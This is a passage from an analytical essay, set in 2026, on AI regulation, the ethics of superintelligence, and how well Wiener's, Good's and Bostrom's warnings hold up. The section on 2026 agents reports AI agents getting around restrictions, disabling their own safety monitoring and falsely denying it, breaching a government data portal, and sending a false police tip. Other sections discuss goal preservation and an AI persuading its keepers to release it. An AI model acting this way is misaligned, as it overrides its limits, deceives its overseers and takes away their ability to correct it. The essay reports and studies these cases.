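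Even the first row needs some caution, because a hundredfold longer time horizon does not make a system a hundred times as dangerous. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that harm comes from deployment, regulators should also watch the adoption of AI, which is much slower than the growth in time horizons. The calculation matters most for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption, such as a few people misusing a very capable system or a developer losing control of one.

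At this pace, fixed limits in laws soon become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. When negotiators agreed on that threshold in December 2023, very few models exceeded it, but by June 2025 more than 30 did. The act lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law, much as the Montreal Protocol let governments tighten their limits.

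Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should make governments reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Deciding in advance would shorten the delay, because officials could argue about the response before they needed it, but it would not help with harms that nobody had thought of.

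### AI rules in December 2026

The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, still relies mainly on promises at the federal level. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

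Only four months separate the signing from the standards, or about one doubling of the time horizon at the faster rate. But the companies can abandon a promise just as quickly. Seven companies had already promised the White House in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out, that outside experts would help test their systems before release, so the first response to AI came even sooner after the technology appeared than Asilomar did. More than three years later, Congress has still not made such testing compulsory.

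Three major proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

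Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it tomorrow, time horizons could grow 32-fold before then at the faster rate, or sixfold at the slower one. But while regulators normally try to catch up with a technology, the draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios) reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China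 leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit any weapons, and the two governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty only five years later, which would be a very long delay at the current pace of AI.

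## Can the ethical problems of superintelligence be foreseen?

Governments could respond to AI sooner if they foresaw the problems it would cause, but foreseeing a moral problem is different from knowing what people ought to do about it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that the press confuses the two, as though everyone already knew what was right and only the technology were uncertain. In his view, killing with AI is a problem for ethics only where we don't readily know whether it is permissible.

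A forecast might correctly predict that by 2040 millions of people will prefer AI companions to human friends, and even that most voters will approve. Their approval would not make the practice good, because people come to accept bad things as well as good ones. If future approval justified a practice, a company could justify any product by getting enough people used to it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difficulty with Archimedes. Suppose he had built a long-lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. The machine would have preserved a mistake he did not know he was making. Letting its values drift at random would not have helped, since most random changes to a moral code are foolish. We are in the same position relative to the future, so they advise against building a machine around an improved version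 of today's ethics and argue that it would need a way to tell moral progress from mere change.

A forecast of the values people will hold in 2500 would describe only how values will change. It would be evidence of what is right if we had reason to think people would change their minds because of better arguments or more knowledge, rather than habit or propaganda.

### Accidents, misuse and unequal gains

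History is more useful for predicting which problems will arise, because new technologies keep causing the same kinds of trouble, such as accidents, misuse and unequal access. Cars crashed, nuclear fission led to bombs, and electric light took decades to reach most homes. AI fits the pattern so far. Epic's hospital tool missed most cases of sepsis, and poorer countries use the latest digital technologies less than rich ones do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) gives an example of possible misuse, in which researchers got a program for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

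Someone who knew only that AI would be powerful and widely used could have predicted accidents, misuse and unequal gains. But such a general prediction would not have given anyone a reason to check a particular hospital tool.

The philosopher Philip Brey (2012) tries to make such predictions more specific. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, he proposes studying a technology's ethical issues while researchers are still developing it or companies are just introducing it. He considers uncertainty the main obstacle and thinks that only sound forecasting can overcome it. Brey divides the work into three levels. At the technology level, one might ask whether anybody can understand how a trained neural network reaches its decisions; at the artifact level, whether a chatbot should remember what its users tell it; and at the application level, whether a bank may use AI to refuse loans.

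Bostrom and Yudkowsky's paper contains a good example of this kind of foresight. They imagined a bank whose program is never given an applicant's race but approves fewer and fewer black applicants. An auditor might find that the program was using addresses in poor neighborhoods, or might find nothing if it was a complicated neural network. Nine years later, opacity and bias were two of the main topics in Müller's survey. The example was partly about the present, though, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky remarked that something like it might already be happening.

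Application-level problems are the hardest to foresee because they depend on what people decide to do with a product. Brey's method is also subject to the Collingridge dilemma, since its forecasts are least reliable when they would be most useful.

Some critics conclude from the historical pattern that superintelligence needs no special study. They argue that the serious risks come from ordinary human failings, such as carelessness and malice, and that we should work on those. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if rash delegation and poor coordination also count as human failings, then human failings cause every technological disaster. The claim is then true, but no one can use it to decide which precautions to take.

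### How the ventilator changed death

A harder problem for forecasters is that emerging technologies can destabilize the moral norms we need to discuss whether those technologies are desirable, as Swierstra (2013) argues in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*.

The definition of death is a clear case. Until the mid-twentieth century, doctors declared a patient dead when the heart and breathing had stopped for good. Mechanical ventilators could then keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working. By the old standard, such a patient was alive. In December 1967, surgeons in Cape Town performed the first transplant of a human heart, which gave doctors a new reason to care about the exact moment of death. The next year, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death. It mentioned the burden on families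 and hospitals and the controversy that the old definition could cause when surgeons needed organs.

Many countries adopted similar rules, but at different times. Japan did not recognize brain death in law until 1997, and at first did so only for people who had agreed in writing to donate their organs.

A forecaster in 1950 might well have predicted that ventilators would be scarce and expensive, but the debate over brain death would have been much harder to predict, because whether a patient was dead did not yet look like a moral question. Even a forecaster who foresaw the Harvard proposal would not have known whether to support it. The need for organs explains why the definition of death changed when it did, but it doesn't show that the new definition was correct.

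Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors study this case along with the contraceptive pill and the early pregnancy test. They argue that earlier accounts of such changes leave out moral uncertainty, the period when people no longer know what is right and have to work it out. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra list six ways technology alters morality. The pill fits at least two of them, since it gave women a new option and shifted the balance of power in their relationships. It also removed a practical reason for the norm against sex before marriage, so many people had to decide whether the norm had any other basis.

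In *Exploring techno-moral change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) explore moral change in advance by writing several scenarios of how people might argue about a new technology and how their moral views might shift as a result. They base these scenarios on patterns of argument that recur whenever a new technology arrives. Their example was a future pill against obesity. Effective weight-loss drugs have since become common, so researchers could now check the scenario against real debates.

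The method helps most with what *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* (2015) calls soft impacts, such as changes in habits and relationships, as opposed to injuries or pollution. The article considers them morally ambiguous, largely because the standards for judging them change too. We could correctly forecast that teenagers will become attached to AI companions and still not know whether the attachment is an unhealthy dependence, as an adult today may see it, or an ordinary friendship, as people who grew up with such companions may see it.

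### Bostrom's case for an exception

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence would be a different kind of problem rather than an extreme case of a familiar one, because a general superintelligence could make its own plans and act on its own goals.

When an ordinary technology causes harm, people can usually study what went wrong and fix it. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, since that would mean fewer paperclips. If it could also plan better than people, they might never be able to correct their mistake. He added that software is easy to copy, that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that an artificial mind need not have human motives. For these reasons he warned against predicting superintelligence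 by extrapolating from earlier breakthroughs.

The argument requires only a capable system with a goal that people would reject. The system need not be malicious or conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why that makes safety engineering harder. The designers of a nuclear reactor list what could go wrong inside it, such as a stuck valve, and make each failure harmless. Deep Blue's programmers could not do this for chess moves, because if they had been able to predict every move, the program would have played no better than they did. But they could predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Engineers of a general AI would similarly have to verify what the system is trying to achieve, because they could not check everything it might do.

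The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* objects that much of the theory of existential risk is too deterministic. Some supporters of the theory think they can know that superintelligence will kill everyone without knowing anything about the world in which people will use it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is certain of disaster. Bostrom's 2003 argument is more modest, since it shows how a disaster could happen but also allows for a friendly superintelligence.

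Other critics argue that people would have many chances to intervene before things got that far. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt once suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the machines off, though he has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse. Swoboda and colleagues accept that decisions made before a superintelligence exists could prevent a disaster. They have less confidence in decisions made afterward, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion.

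Bostrom's advice on timing is more doubtful, because it is sound only if developers can hurry without becoming much less careful. He thought a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, and therefore wanted it built "with great care, as soon as possible". Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the probability is 80%. But if haste raised the risk from superintelligence above 28%, building it first would make survival less likely.

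### Would a more intelligent system be more moral?

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to answer moral questions more reliably than people do, to the extent that reasoning can answer them. It may therefore recognize that it should not harm us, as many people hope, but this would not ensure that it acts accordingly, just as a con artist can be perceptive and still cheat people.

Immanuel Kant provides the best philosophical support for the hope that a superintelligent machine would act morally. He held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not, and that reason alone can move such a being to obey it. On this view, a perfectly rational machine would not turn people into paperclips, because doing so would be bad reasoning, much like breaking a promise while relying on everyone else to keep theirs.

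The opposite view goes back to David Hume, who thought reason can tell us how to get what we want but not what to want. Bostrom later called a version of this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The orthogonality thesis concerns skill at achieving goals, and a Kantian can grant that a machine might have enormous skill of this kind without being fully rational. Kant also did not think people were perfectly rational, since we often know our duty but follow other inclinations instead. Training may give AI systems something like inclinations too, in which case they would be more like us than like a perfectly rational being. So even if Kant was right about morality, developers could not rely on greater ability to make a system good.

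People also sometimes read too much into the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but not that this is likely. Developers train their models on human writing and then reward behavior they approve of, so they are not choosing at random from all possible goals. Experiments are needed to find out how well this works.

One ethical problem is whether good goals would last in a machine that could rewrite itself. Kurzweil has argued that no precaution can hold back an intelligent being. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that being able to become hostile is different from wanting to. Gandhi, for example, would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he did not want people to die. But by the same logic, a machine with a bad goal would refuse to have it changed to a good one.

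Comparisons of intelligence also mislead people about moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. Many people believe that humans have a higher status than mice because we can reason and are aware of ourselves. If so, a superintelligence might seem to rank as far above us as we do above mice. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's version of this view, it would not rank above us, because any conscious being with the reasoning abilities of a normal adult has full moral status. They also mention the view that moral status has no degrees but that some beings have more significant interests than others. On that view, a superintelligence's interests could still outweigh ours, since it might have more at stake in its own survival than we have in ours.

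### Minds that run fast and copy themselves

The same paper proposes two principles for deciding which machines matter morally. If two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status even if one is made of silicon and the other of living cells. The same is true if engineers designed one and the other was born. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare denying the first principle to racism.

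Neither principle implies that a computer can be conscious. Both begin with "if", and nobody knows how to check whether the condition is true. We hardly ever doubt that other people are conscious, because they behave like us and have brains like ours. A machine might behave like a person but be built quite differently inside, and perhaps it could reason as well as we do while feeling nothing.

Even if everyone accepted both principles, some questions would have no precedent. A person's mind copied onto a computer might run a thousand times as fast as the original brain, so it would live through about 17 minutes in one second of clock time. A four-year prison sentence measured by the clock would feel like 4,000 years to that mind, while one measured by the mind's own experience would be over in 35 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, without arguing for it, that experienced time is what matters.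 If so, one second of pain for a mind running at a million times human speed would be as bad as eleven and a half days of pain for a human, and doctors might have to treat fast minds first.

Copying also brings two norms into conflict. Most people think that everyone may decide how many children to have, and people in richer countries expect the state to support children whose parents can't. Suppose a digital person and all its copies each make a new copy every hour. After a day there would be nearly 17 million of them, all needing electricity. At least one of the two norms would have to change. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that many of our moral rules hold only under conditions we rarely notice, such as children taking years to grow up.

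These are conditional forecasts, which even Popper allowed. They show which rules would fail if such minds existed, without predicting when or whether they will. In 2011 Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that hardly anyone attributed moral status to existing AI. In 2024 *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, urged companies to prepare for the realistic possibility that some systems would soon matter morally. Good's 1962 question about machines and pain has become more pressing, but nobody has answered it.

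### Wiener, Good and Bostrom against the agents of 2026

Warnings about machines that go beyond their instructions are easier to check. According to Muehlhauser, Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener soon gave more detailed reasons for concern. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He inferred that a machine could escape its makers' control just by being faster than they were, even if it was no more intelligent.

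Wiener's first worry was that people would give a machine the wrong purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles it couldn't sell. His second worry was that people would learn too late when to turn a machine off. He compared them to patients whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel what position they are in. He also thought it contradictory to want a slave who is both intelligent and completely obedient, and expected the same difficulty with machines.

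Good had written a year earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that machines able to improve themselves might bring either utopia or human extinction. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. In 1965, he required the first ultraintelligent machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote him often leave this condition out. They also tend to omit the 1965 paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

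By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and one agent then falsely denied having done so.

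Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's filters marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic detected and reported it two months later.

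| Warning | Evidence from 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener: machines will pursue a purpose we did not quite intend | Agents got around restrictions to finish their tasks | Right |
| Wiener: people will notice too late | Delays of two to three months before outsiders learned of incidents | Right about the delay, less so about its cause |
| Good: we can control the machine only if it is docile | Agents weakened monitoring, and one gave a false account of it | His condition does not reliably hold |
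| Bostrom: a system will protect its goals from change | A few signs in models' reasoning | Not yet clear |
| Bostrom: the first superintelligence may be unstoppable | None, since these systems are not superintelligent | Untested |

Wiener's forecast was the best. He expected the delay to come from the speed of machines. These agents do work fast, but the months of silence also reflect how companies monitor their systems and whom they tell. Good made the machine's docility a condition rather than predicting it, and he offered no way to meet that condition.

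The evidence for Bostrom's prediction is harder to interpret. OpenAI said that the agents that weakened its monitoring might just have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks may remove whatever is in its way, including a monitor, without caring about its own long-term goals. A better test is whether a system tries to avoid being changed when doing so doesn't help with its current task. The safety lab Apollo Research came closer to this test in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect later models, and seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

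The 19 cases cannot be turned into a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many million tasks the agents completed without incident. The direct harm was small, and the developers could still intervene. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The incidents confirm the mechanism that Wiener described, but they were far smaller than the disasters that Good and Bostrom had in mind.

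### What the warnings missed

Wiener and Good worried about machines acting against their owners' wishes, but many of the harms in Müller's survey come from systems that do what their owners want, such as collecting data about users, holding their attention and exploiting their biases. Müller also expected fake recordings to make real ones harder to trust.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5% on average, so no single worry dominates. Bostrom had anticipated the top two in 2003, when he wrote about advanced weapons and warned that developers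 might make a superintelligence serve only themselves. But disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality appear in neither his paper nor Wiener's.

Bostrom foresaw that AI would be persuasive, and he feared that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer would talk its keepers into releasing it. He did not foresee that companies would deliberately offer persuasive systems to the public, or that some users would become attached to them.

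He also advised designers to give a superintelligence one explicit top goal, which he expected it to keep reliably. Today's developers train neural networks whose goals are not written in the code, so nobody can check them by reading the program. In 2011 Bostrom and Yudkowsky still hoped that methods based on probability theory would make an AI's goals more predictable. As with the forecasts from the 2008 debate, the general concern about an AI's goals has held up better than the guess about how developers would set them.

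### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

Some critics think these warnings are themselves harmful. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the most forceful recent case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that talk of extinction turns questions about corporate accountability, workers and biased algorithms into puzzles about imaginary machines. It also flatters the companies that build AI by presenting them as the only ones responsible enough to do so. Meanwhile, algorithms direct the movements of Amazon warehouse workers, and hardly anyone in power discusses it.

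The editors of *Nature* had made a similar complaint in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

O'Sullivan's best evidence concerns policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned civil rights and labor, but by his account it placed its strongest obligations on developers of the largest future models. Britain set up a task force that focused on extreme risks. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He says that experts have always put human-level AI a couple of decades away, but the median forecast on Metaculus has at times been much later than that and at other times much sooner.

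Swoboda and colleagues tested the argument premise by premise and found most of it unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They cite Biden's order too, as proof that politicians had not forgotten bias, fraud and lost jobs. (One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

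Both sides can use the same order because O'Sullivan is concerned with which risks get the strictest rules, while Swoboda and colleagues are concerned with whether present harms get attention at all. These two measures can move in opposite directions. If present harms receive 60% of a $10 million budget and later 30% of a $30 million budget, their share halves but their funding rises from $6 million to $9 million. To show that talk of extinction diverts resources from present harms, critics would need evidence of how much those harms would have received without it, and neither side has that evidence.

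*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which remained higher than their concern about catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the third and largest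 experiment.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. But five headlines cannot show what happens when foundations, ministries and universities spend years on one set of risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators as an open question. O'Sullivan's complaint is mainly about those institutions, so the experiments leave much of it unrefuted.

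The choice between addressing present and future harms may also be less stark than either side suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could worsen other existential risks. Some remedies also address both kinds of harm. A rule requiring companies to report quickly when an agent enters a system without permission would have helped the Australian government in 2026, and it would matter far more if the agent were a superintelligence.
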